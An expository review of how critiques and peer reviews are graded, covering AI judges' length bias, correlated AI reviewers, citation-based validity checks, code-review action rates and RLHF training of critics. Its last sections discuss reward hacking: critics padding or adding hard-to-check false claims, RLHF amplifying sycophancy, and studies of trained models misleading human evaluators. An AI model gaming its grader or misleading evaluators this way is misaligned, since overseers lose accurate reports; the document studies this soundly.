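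The two studies also defined errors differently. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study failed an item if they had even a slight doubt about it or found it unclear. The Harvard audit counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims that nobody could verify still counted toward the total. Suppose a review makes 100 claims, of which the manuscript contradicts 5 and nobody can verify 50. Its error rate is 5% by the audit's rule, but 10% among the claims that could be checked.

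This rule may have helped the AI reviews in particular. The weakness that Kim and colleagues' scientists reported most often was ignorance of a field's norms. Manuscripts seldom describe those norms, so an unreasonable demand for data that nobody in the field publishes would usually pass the Harvard audit.

Kim and colleagues had scientists from the paper's subfield do the checking. EconoTimes does not say who or what checked the claims in the Harvard audit. If a model did, the audit has the same weakness as the AI judge, since a model may accept a claim that another model accepted.

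Experts could settle much of this by rechecking a random sample. About 140 claims of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 5.5% versus 15.9%. At ten minutes per claim, the rechecking would take about 47 hours.

### Longer and more elaborate critiques

AI graders can favour length much as people do. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models critique answers to tasks that combine images and text. Each model judged whether an answer was correct and wrote a critique of it. GPT-4.1 then graded the critique from 0 to 10 against a reference critique, which counted as an 8. GPT-4o, which was given the correct answer, wrote the reference.

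Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 tended to give higher scores to longer, more elaborate critiques. Readers can also use their results to compare GPT-4.1's scores with a simpler measure of accuracy, how often each model was right about whether the answer was correct.

| Model | Right about the answer | Score for its critiques |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90.0% | 7.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 8.51 |
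| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.4% | 6.91 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.1% | 8.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.9% | 8.22 |

The most accurate model ranked fourth of these five on its written critiques. The two Qwen models were almost equally accurate, but their critique scores differ by 1.3 points. Three models scored above 8, so the judge rated their critiques higher on average than a reference written with the answer key, even though these models misjudged 13 to 17% of the answers.

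Bias does not explain all of these gaps, because a critique also deserves credit for explaining a flaw well, beyond reaching the correct verdict. Across all the models tested, the weakest at judging answers also tended to get low scores. But among the leading models, the scores were a poor guide to which one was right most often. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

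In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models, including GPT-5, review 50 papers submitted to the ICLR conference and 31 from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5 then rated the reviews, including its own, with access to the manuscripts. They conclude that AI reviews can receive high overall scores despite generic criticism, thin evidence and excessive praise.

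They also counted how many of the human reviewers' criticisms each review contained. GPT-5's conference reviews averaged 3,447 words and contained 52% of the criticisms, compared with 454 words and 27% for human reviews. To adjust for length, the researchers calculated how many matches each review would contain on average if it were randomly cut to the number of criticisms that one human reviewer typically makes. For example, if 6 of a review's 30 criticisms match, a random selection of 10 will contain 2 matches on average. After this adjustment, GPT-5 did about as well as a human reviewer.

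A grader that scores total coverage would therefore prefer GPT-5's reviews, while one that scores coverage per criticism would find little difference. The complaint about generic criticism fits GPT-5 less well, because its conference reviews were more specific than the human ones on the researchers' own measure of detail. It also covered 46% of the criticisms classed as essential but only 12% of the minor ones.

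### When models agree with each other

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe a "hivemind effect" in which AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do. They measured similarity by converting each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording. Identical texts score 1. Reviews of the same ICLR paper averaged 0.81 for humans and 0.88 for AI. Reviews of different papers should have less in common, and they averaged 0.47 for humans and 0.65 for GPT-5.1.

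Stock phrases account for some of this. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The measure also picks up wording, so two reviews can look similar because they share a style. But the difference between AI and human reviews of the same paper grew when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions.

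The scores that AI reviewers gave to papers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers disagree a lot too, so some of that gap is to be expected. If two reviewers measure the same quality and differ only by random error, the correlation between them should be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With 0.49 for the AI reviewers and 0.34 for the human ones (the average in Bornmann and colleagues' review), that is

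√(0.49 × 0.34) = 0.41

The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that part of the AI reviewers' agreement was about something the human reviewers did not see or value.

Not every model shows this pattern. On Fichtl and colleagues' 50 ICLR papers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, while scores from the two open models, Llama and Qwen, had almost none. Both studies are also about models that grade papers rather than critiques. Li reasonably extends Baumann and colleagues' argument to criticize King and Worthington's AI judge, but none of these studies measured whether AI judges of critiques share the same errors.

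Baumann and colleagues also showed that AI reviewers are easy to influence. They gave a model a paper and an AI review of it, asked it to rewrite the paper, and resubmitted the result to the AI reviewers. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average without any new research. They attribute the gain to style, but the model had seen the review and could also have clarified a point that the reviewer had misunderstood. A developer could try the same with critiques by having a model polish them before an AI judge compares them with a rival's.

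### Judging a single criticism

A win rate over many reviews can hide mistakes about individual criticisms. To look for such mistakes, Cooper and colleagues had models apply their rubric for philosophical critiques and compared the results with expert ratings.

One of the largest errors they found concerns the weaker critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 and the three experts gave it these ratings:

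| Dimension | Claude Opus 4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.0 | 1, 1 and 1 |
| Strength | 0.9 | 0, 0 and 0.1 |
| Correctness | 1.0 | 0.2, 0 and 0 |

The model's account of what the critique attacks matched the experts'. The model also identified that the first premise describes a belief, which defeats the critique. But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content" and gave the critique nearly full marks.

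The critique resembles a famous and often correct objection, that an argument's premises contain a hidden moral assumption. A grader that recognizes the objection without testing it against this premise will wrongly accept the critique. Cooper and colleagues call the mistake fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models a few worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some but not all of these failures.

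To compare graders, Cooper and colleagues check every pair of critiques of the same text. The error for a pair is zero if the model ranks the two in the same order as the expert. If the model reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's two scores. Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0, 0.35 and 1, and a model gives them 0.9, 0.3 and 0.95. The model has reversed only the first two, so its average error is 0.35 divided by the three pairs, or about 0.12. This is low even though the model gave 0.9 to a critique that the expert scored 0. A good ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate, and the researchers also use a measure based on the size of the scoring errors.

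Among the 2025 models tested, those that were more capable in general were also better at this task, but letting a model reason at length before answering did not usually help. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by recognizing the researchers' style, without following the arguments. In their dataset, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong.

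Kim and colleagues' benchmark, PeerReview Bench, also automates expert criteria. It applies the scientists' questions about correctness, significance and evidence to new reviews without asking the scientists again. GPT-5.4 has an F1 of 41.4% on it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 48.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 50.5%. These scores measure the reviews that the models write, not the accuracy of AI graders.

Among public reviewing tools tested on the benchmark, CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) reports a precision of 95.5% for its own tool, compared with 59.8% for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 57.6% for OpenAIReview. The CMU tool is built on the script that produced the AI reviews in Kim and colleagues' study, where scientists judged only 82 to 86% of the items correct. The tool's score may be higher because newer models are more accurate, or because the automatic grader is more lenient than the scientists were.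 Having scientists rate a sample of the tool's reviews would show which explanation is right.

Precision also favours short reviews here. The CMU tool averaged 4.7 items per review, compared with 11.1 and 18.6 for the other two. Multiplying these counts by precision gives roughly 4.5 good items for CMU, 6.6 for Stanford and 10.7 for OpenAIReview.

### Scoring critiques without an answer key

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, measure how much one critique helps a language model predict another, independently written critique of the same work, rather than asking the model which critique is better. Two critics who have both studied a program closely will tend to notice the same bug, so one critique makes the other easier to predict.

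A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text. The score for critique A, given a second critique B, is

score = log₂ P(B given A and a summary of the work) − log₂ P(B given the summary)

The average of this score over many works estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

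Suppose 20% of critics notice the fault in the Python function that returns the same list n times, but B has a 60% chance of naming it when A has named it. If B names it, A earns log₂(0.6/0.2), or 1.58 bits. If B does not, A loses 1 bit, because log₂(0.4/0.8) is −1. A's average score is 0.6 × 1.58 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.55 bits. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of content.

| What critique A contains | Chance that B makes the point, before reading A | After reading A | Average score |
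|---|---|---|---|
| The real fault | 20% | 60% | 0.55 bits |
| The real fault plus padding | 20% | 60% | 0.55 bits |
| A stock remark that most critics make | 60% | 66% | 0.01 bits |
| A false claim that A and B are both prone to make | 5% | 50% | 1.20 bits |

Padding doesn't raise the score because it adds no information about the program. Repeating a point three times or rewriting it more elegantly only rearranges what the reader already had, which can't reveal anything more about the program. Stock remarks raise the score very little because they were already predictable to the model.

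The summary in the formula keeps a review from gaining credit for copying the paper's abstract, which is partly how Goldberg and colleagues padded their reviews. An abstract helps to predict what another reviewer will discuss, but copying it adds nothing if the model already has it.

The guarantee applies to the true probabilities, but a language model only estimates them, so padding can still change the score a little. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the method was harder to manipulate by rewording or lengthening critiques than a GPT-4o grader, and its scores were about as closely related to human ratings as the grader's were.

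But the score rewards agreement, which is only a proxy for accuracy. Gemini 3.0 Pro found the half-second pause in the health monitor's code, a criticism other reviewers were unlikely to make. That criticism would earn no credit, even if it was correct. A false claim that nobody else makes also earns no credit on average, so the method does little to penalize careless critics.

Shared errors are worse, as the last row of the table shows. A false claim that both critics are prone to make gets more than twice the score of the real fault, because it is more distinctive. Two AI critics are more likely to share such errors than two people are, given how much more their criticisms overlap. The second critique should therefore come from a person, but that is getting harder to ensure. People submitted all 75,800 of the ICLR 2026 reviews that Baumann and colleagues collected, yet a detector classed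 21% as written entirely by AI.

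## Checking grades against what happens later

Human and AI graders both judge a critique by reading it, and researchers can check their grades against later events. For example, if a critic warns that a function mixes up users' data, and the company later traces a leak to that function, the critic was right, however graders rated the warning. The longest record of such comparisons comes from peer review, but most of it concerns reviewers' scores for papers and grant applications rather than the quality of their individual criticisms.

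### What each outcome can test

Suppose a reviewer recommends rejecting a paper because its sample is too small, and almost nobody cites the paper later. The low citation count somewhat supports the verdict, but it doesn't show that the sample was too small. Other researchers may have found the topic dull. To test the criticism itself, somebody would have to repeat the study with a larger sample.

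| Later event | What it can test | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| The author revises the paper | A single criticism | Authors may give in to a wrong comment to satisfy a reviewer |
| A developer changes the code | A single criticism | Trivial fixes are cheap, and the developer might have made the change anyway |
| A journal accepts the paper | The verdict | The reviews helped to decide the outcome |
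| Other researchers cite the paper | The verdict | Citations also depend on the field, the topic, the paper's age and the journal's fame |
| The journal corrects or retracts the paper | A single criticism, if the notice names the same fault | Many errors never lead to a notice, and a notice can take years |
| Another team repeats the study | Mainly the verdict on the main result | A repeat can fail by chance or because conditions differ |

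When authors act on a good critique, they can also remove the evidence that it was right. If a reviewer spots a wrong dose in a table, the author fixes it before publication and the journal never has to print a correction, as it might have done if the reviewer had missed the error. A researcher who wants to test critiques against later corrections therefore needs critiques that did not reach the authors in time to change the paper.

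Whether an editor follows a reviewer's recommendation is a particularly poor test of the review's quality. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* cites a study in which editors' ratings of reviews had little correlation with whether they followed the recommendations. This makes sense, because an editor can think highly of a review and still decide against its recommendation.

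### Following the papers that journals reject

To test a journal's decisions, researchers have to follow the papers it rejected as well as those it published. *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* did this for a leading chemistry journal that considered 1,899 manuscripts in 2000. The journal rejected 1,021 of them, and 959 of those (94%) later appeared in other journals. The researchers counted each paper's citations over the three years after its publication year, so older papers had no advantage.

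The comparison still isn't entirely fair. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* points out that rejected manuscripts may improve through the first journal's comments and later rounds of review. A "halo effect" biases the comparison in the other direction, because authors disproportionately cite what appears in prominent journals.

*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* offers some evidence that the halo does not explain all of the difference in citations. Articles in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* averaged 34.4 citations, while manuscripts it rejected that were published in other journals averaged 13.7. Of the rejected manuscripts, 57% went to journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles), but only 38% received more citations than the original journal's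 articles from the same year.

Three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*, had a more mixed record in judging 1,008 manuscripts. They published 62, other journals published 757, and the other 189 disappeared or changed radically. Generally, the papers that reviewers liked more received more citations later. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, including one they rejected twice.

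The three journals published only 62 of the 819 papers that came out, or 7.6%. If they had picked papers at random, the chance of missing all of the top 14 would have been 0.924¹⁴, or about 33%. Missing them therefore doesn't show that the journals were worse than chance at picking future successes, though it gives no sign that they were good at it either.

It is also weak evidence about reviewers, because 12 of the 15 most-cited papers had been rejected without review by editors at one or more of the journals. Some of those decisions may have been sensible, since an excellent laboratory study can be a poor fit for a journal that practising doctors read.

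### Why selection hides a real link

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS in 2014, checked seven years later how often other researchers had cited that year's papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* compares the reviewers' average quality scores with these citation counts, using a logarithmic scale for the counts so that a few heavily cited papers do not dominate.

| Papers | Number | Correlation between score and citations |
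|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 414 | 0.05 |
| Rejected, but found online later | 680 | 0.22 |

For accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations is too small to distinguish from zero. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than strong ones. But some of this gap would appear even if reviewers judged both equally well. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, so their scores differ too little to predict much, while luck and fashion affect their citations as much as those of other papers.

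A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If r is the correlation among all submissions, the correlation in a selected group is

r(selected) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores in the selected group, divided by the spread among all submissions. Suppose r is 0.30, scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter. Then u is about 0.49 for the accepted papers and 0.73 for the rejected ones, and the formula gives correlations of 0.15 and 0.22, respectively.

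I chose 0.30 to match the figure for rejected papers, so only the accepted papers test the calculation.

The observed correlation of 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15. Selection can therefore explain much of the gap, and there is moderate evidence that reviewers also struggled to tell strong papers apart.

The tracked papers are also a selected sample, because the search found only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. The most-cited of those 680 had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

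For accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations (correlation 0.25) better than their quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. The correlation is not evidence that confident criticisms are more often right, because citations don't measure whether a reviewer's criticisms were correct.

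A company that tests an AI critic can run into the same selection problem. If it shows programmers only the critic's highest-graded comments and tracks what happens to those, the grades will seem to predict very little. It should also track a random sample of low-graded comments.

### A weak predictor for one grant and a useful one for thousands

Two analyses of the same grants seem to reach opposite conclusions about peer review. The US National Institutes of Health gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better. The first analysis covered more than 130,000 grants that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008. It compared grants from the same field and year and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. Grants with scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The difference was larger for the most successful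 research, with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time. Even among grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

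Selection explains part of the difference. Scores in the smaller group had a spread of about 5.6 points, compared with 10.2 in the full set. Reversing the formula above raises the correlation from about 0.09 to 0.16. That still explains only 2.5% of the variation, so adding the weaker grants back would not make the score a good predictor.

The two analyses mostly address different questions. The first estimates an average difference over many grants, and the second measures how well a score predicts the outcome of a single grant. Fang and colleagues also found an average difference, of 9.6 citations per percentile point, so a five-point gap corresponds to 48 citations on average. That average is useful for comparing large groups of grants but gives little help in choosing between two, because citation counts typically vary by hundreds from grant to grant. Fang and colleagues suggest that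 the agency could identify the best fifth of applications and choose among them by lottery.

A noisy outcome can therefore help compare critics even if it cannot settle whether a particular critique was good. Telling a 54% success rate from a coin flip takes about 1,200 independent pairs. Few human reviewers will ever write that many reviews, but an AI critic can do so in a day.

### Review length and later citations

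If long reviews lead to better papers, graders who prefer them may be partly right. Maddi and Miotti (2024), in *On The Peer Review Reports*, examined 57,482 papers for which a reviewer had recorded a report on Publons, a website where researchers list their reviewing work. Papers with a report of at least 947 words had significantly more citations than those with a report of under 232 words, after adjusting for the journal's impact factor, the field, the year, the number of funders and other influences on citations.

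Only about 10% of the reports were that long, and the median was 302 words, so the result isn't evidence that lengthening an ordinary review from 200 words to 400 would help.

Maddi and Miotti interpret longer reviews as a sign that the reviewer asked for more improvements, but they acknowledge other explanations. Reviewers may write more about papers that are already good, and those who list their work on Publons may pick the reviews they are proud of. The data include only published papers, so they don't cover long reviews that led to rejection. For most papers, the data also include only one report, though the authors may have had to respond to several.

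They suggest that later research compare early drafts with the published papers to see whether long reviews led to larger changes, which would be a better test of the proposed mechanism. Researchers would then have to judge whether those changes were improvements, because a reviewer can also make an author add pointless analysis.

### A randomized trial of AI feedback to reviewers

Authors and developers often change their work without any critique, so a count of changes exaggerates a critic's influence. A control group shows how many changes would have happened anyway. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with a control group at the ICLR conference. Their AI system criticized the reviews, so reviewers received the criticism instead of authors.

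The system looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, suggested feedback. Further copies merged the suggestions, removed inaccurate or nitpicking ones and put the rest into a standard format. The system ran automatic checks before sending any feedback. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and reviewers could ignore it.

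About half of the conference's 44,831 reviews were randomly assigned to the feedback group. Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, 26.6% changed afterwards. In the control group, which received no feedback, 9.4% changed, more than a third of that rate.

The 17-point difference slightly overstates the effect of being in the feedback group. It leaves out 2,692 reviewers in that group who received no feedback because the system rated their reports good enough, and leaving them out makes the two groups less comparable. If we count everyone in the feedback group, at least 22.4% of the reviews changed, and the difference is at least 13 points.

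Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the 69,836 suggestions, also judged that reviewers took up 12,222 of them, or about 17.5%. Taking up a suggestion did not always improve the review. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The feedback pointed out that the paper seemed to contain such results, so the reviewer asked for results on a newer version of Llama with a particular dataset. The new question was more specific, but it gave the author an extra experiment to consider. Another reviewer copied two questions from the feedback word for word, which takes a few seconds and little thought.

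Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews by people who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Across all the reviews that changed, revision added 80 words on average, and the padding trial at NeurIPS showed that raters can reward length alone. The 89% is decent evidence that people liked the changes, but weaker evidence that the criticisms became more accurate.

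The random assignment provides firmer evidence about later events. Authors' replies to reviewers in the feedback group were 6% longer, and those reviewers' responses were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues call this greater engagement, though a longer reply may also mean more work for the author. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zou and Thakkar note in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that the system was meant to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against papers. Acceptance was therefore a poor test of whether it worked.

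### How often developers act on AI comments

Code review produces outcomes much faster, because a developer often responds to a comment within hours. But the share of comments that developers act on ranges from under 1% to over 70% across published studies, partly because researchers count different things.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes? (2025)* examined automated code review tools on GitHub, using a language model to judge whether later changes to the code dealt with each comment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review (2026)* covered 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and counted how often suggested code ended up in the project. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution (2026)* cites a figure from Beko, a home appliance maker, for the share of automated comments that were "resolved".

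| Comments | What counted as action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated comments at Beko | The comment was resolved | 73.8% |
| AI suggestions in 300 open-source projects | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% |
| AI comments on GitHub, by tool | A later change addressed the comment | 0.9–19.2% |
| Human comments in the same GitHub study | A later change addressed the comment | 60% |

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* separates three events that can be conflated in such rates: applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and fixing the bug. A developer can close a discussion because the comment was wrong, or apply an edit that leaves the bug in place. The Beko figure can therefore be accurate even if fewer than 73.8% of the comments led to a fix.

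The large gap between human and AI comments in the GitHub study partly reflects factors other than accuracy. Tools that commented on a block of changed lines had rates of 6.5 to 19.2%, compared with 0.9 to 4.2% for those that commented on whole files. A correct criticism may be easier to act on when it sits next to the line it concerns. Also, 87% of the whole-file comments were followed by no further changes, compared with 8.2% of human comments. Some whole-file comments may have arrived after the developer had finished. The tools are also more than a year old, and newer critics may do better.

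Adopting a suggestion does not guarantee that the code improves. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human ones. Extra code can be worthwhile if it handles a dangerous case, but it can also guard against something that never happens.

Whether a project accepts the whole change is an even weaker measure of a comment's quality. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality (2026)*, a study of 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45.2% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes the gap to noisy AI feedback. But people may choose to review the more promising changes, and a critic that correctly finds a fatal bug makes a merge less likely.

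The developer may also be an AI agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For (2026)* found that agents wrote 71.6% of the 39,122 review comments on pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. If one model changes the code just because another model told it to, a wrong comment may get the same response as a correct one.

### How action rates reward trivial and wrong comments

Suppose critic A reports ten serious bugs that each take half a day to fix, and developers fix four before a deadline. Critic B reports ten unclear names that each take a minute to change, and developers change nine. B has an action rate of 90% and A only 40%. With the earlier weights of 10 points for a serious fault and 1 for a nitpick, A scores 40 points for the repairs and B scores 9.

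The ICML programme fits this concern. 87.3% of surveyed authors said that Google's tool had made their papers clearer, while about a third of theory authors reported a significant gap. But Jayaram and colleagues did not measure how many suggestions of each kind the tool made, so the difference may only reflect that unclear sentences are more common than broken proofs.

The ICLR trial provides no evidence that people always prefer trivial suggestions. Reviewers adopted 14% of suggestions about figures and formatting and 18% of those about specific analyses or theory, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant. But the system had already removed many nitpicks, and reviewers only had to reword a comment, not carry out the analysis, so adopting a serious suggestion took little more effort than adopting a minor one.

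Authors also comply with comments they believe are wrong. If a reviewer demands a pointless analysis, running it may take an afternoon, while refusing means writing a careful defence and risking rejection. This pressure is strongest under the rules Li describes, which require authors to answer every comment. A revision is therefore better evidence that a criticism was correct when the author was free to ignore it.

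Developers of AI critics could use a control group, as the ICLR trial did, by running a critic on every code change but showing its comments for only a random half. Suppose programmers later fix the reported fault in 30% of cases when they see the comment and in 12% when they do not. The 18-point difference measures the comment's influence. In the 12% of cases, programmers found the same fault without seeing the comment, which is good evidence that the fault was real. Faults that only the critic noticed would not appear in this figure.

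The experiment should exclude comments about immediate dangers because programmers need to see them. It also works best if researchers report action rates separately for each type of comment and each group of programmers, since newcomers may find it harder to reject a wrong comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk (2026)* takes this approach, dividing comments into 15 categories and comparing a project's core developers with occasional contributors.

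### Checking reported errors with authors and correction notices

Researchers can also ask a published paper's authors to check the errors that an AI critic reports in it. An author has something to lose by confirming an error, so a confirmation is strong evidence that the critic was right. A denial is weaker evidence that the critic was wrong, because the author may be defending the paper. To catch authors who agree without checking, researchers could include a few claims that independent experts know to be false, and tell the authors afterwards.

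Checking critiques against corrections and retractions avoids relying on one person's reply. A researcher gives the AI critic the original version of a paper and checks whether its critique identifies the fault that the journal later announced. The match has to be specific, so if a journal retracts a paper for invented data, a complaint about an unclear graph earns no credit. The paper should also date from after the model's training, because otherwise the model may reproduce the notice from its training data.

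This method is better at confirming criticisms than at rejecting them. If a critic reports an error and no correction follows, the claim may be false, or the error may be real but nobody has acted on it. Someone who knows the subject still has to check those claims.

### The most informative outcome for each kind of work

For computer code, the best outcome is usually a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. In the earlier example, a critic said that all the lists returned by `n_lists` were the same list. These three lines check that claim:

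```python
lists = n_lists(2)
lists[0].append("Ann")
assert lists[1] == []
```

With the planted bug, the second list also contains "Ann", so the test fails, whereas it passes with the original code. A complaint that the function's name is vague can't be tested this way, so nitpicks get no credit, but neither do some serious complaints, such as that the code will be hard to maintain.

Other kinds of work need different evidence:

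| Work | Most informative outcome for a single criticism | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A counterexample to the disputed step | Whether another argument can rescue the theorem |
| Analysis of existing data | A new analysis with the reported fault corrected | Whether other faults remain |
| Experiment | A repeat that changes the disputed feature and keeps the rest the same | Whether a surprising result was due to chance |
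| Review of a paper | A check of the disputed comment against the paper | Whether the comment matters to the field |
| Philosophical argument | A revised argument that avoids the objection | Whether the author was right to give way |

Reanalyzing existing data is especially useful because it tests whether a criticism is important as well as correct. If correcting the reported fault changes an estimated effect from 12% to 11.8%, the critic was right about a minor problem, but if the effect disappears, the fault accounted for the whole result.

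## Training critics on their grades

A small bias in a grader does limited harm when a researcher only uses the grades to compare two critics. But in training, a program grades many thousands of critiques and adjusts the critic each time towards whatever scored well. If the grader slightly overrates long critiques, for example, the critic can end up writing them almost every time.

### When false claims raise the score

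Suppose a grader scores a critique item by item. A true item earns 1 point, and any item earns b points for making the critique look thorough. A false item costs 1 point if the grader notices that it is false, which happens with probability q. If a possible claim has a chance p of being true, adding it changes the expected score by

b + p − q(1 − p)

The claim is worth adding when b + p exceeds q(1 − p), which is the same as p > (q − b)/(1 + q).

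| Bonus for thoroughness (b) | Chance of noticing a false item (q) | A claim is worth adding if its chance of being true is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

With b = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the critic gains by listing claims that are very likely false. Ten claims that each have a 10% chance of being true contain, on average, one true claim and nine false ones. They would add 0.3 points to the score, whereas a grader who caught every false claim and gave no bonus would subtract 8 points. If b is larger than q, even a claim that is certainly false raises the score.

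The numbers are invented, but both weaknesses are realistic. Raters at NeurIPS gave higher marks to padded reviews, and graders often lack the time to check a technical claim.

Taking off 4.7 points for each false claim the grader notices would bring the last threshold in the table back to 0.5. But because some false claims are much easier to notice than others, this heavier penalty would teach the critic to avoid claims that are easy to check and make ones that are hard to check. With the same penalty and bonus, a claim that the grader would catch 90% of the time if it were false is worth adding only if it is at least 77% likely to be true, while one that the grader would catch 5% of the time is worth adding if it is just 3% likely to be true.

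Random checks avoid this problem. Suppose experts examine one item in ten, chosen at random, and the critic loses 10 points for each false item they find. If the experts are always right, the critic loses an average of 1 point per false item, however hard the item is to check, and the threshold is 0.4 for every kind of claim. But large, rare penalties make the reward noisy, so training needs more examples.

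### How training magnifies a bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives mathematically how a bias in the reward changes a model's behaviour. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the same mathematics applies to critiques.

RLHF usually also penalizes a model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the text's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards.

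Suppose 20% of a critic's critiques are padded, and padding raises the reward by 0.5 with everything else equal. The odds of a padded critique start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by e^(0.5β). The same grader bias therefore raises the padded share to 29% if β is 1, 65% if it is 4 and 97% if it is 10. If the original critic never padded its critiques, the share would stay at zero.

To test their account, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, for each of many factual questions. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. When a program then picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, increasing the number of answers made it choose agreement more often on those questions and less often on the others. Stronger training can therefore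 also improve accuracy, if the reward model scores accurate answers higher.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models trained on a flawed reward would also fool people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to solve programming problems. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on judgments of this kind of argument. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

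People then judged answers from before and after training. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program, and could run the code. The answers' correctness barely changed, but approval rose and people accepted far more wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
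| Stories, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model was better at inventing plausible evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

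Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code, which had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

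The researchers repeated the version with the general reward model, this time using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but not all of the original result.

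Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, and they accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead. Their results suggest that developers should at least give the grader the code or manuscript being critiqued. A reward model without it is in the same position as one that scores answers without access to the story.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to better work

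The main alternative is to reward a critique if the work improves after revision, so nobody has to judge which critique looks better. One model, the writer, produces an answer. The critic criticizes it, the writer revises it, and the critic's reward depends on the revised version.

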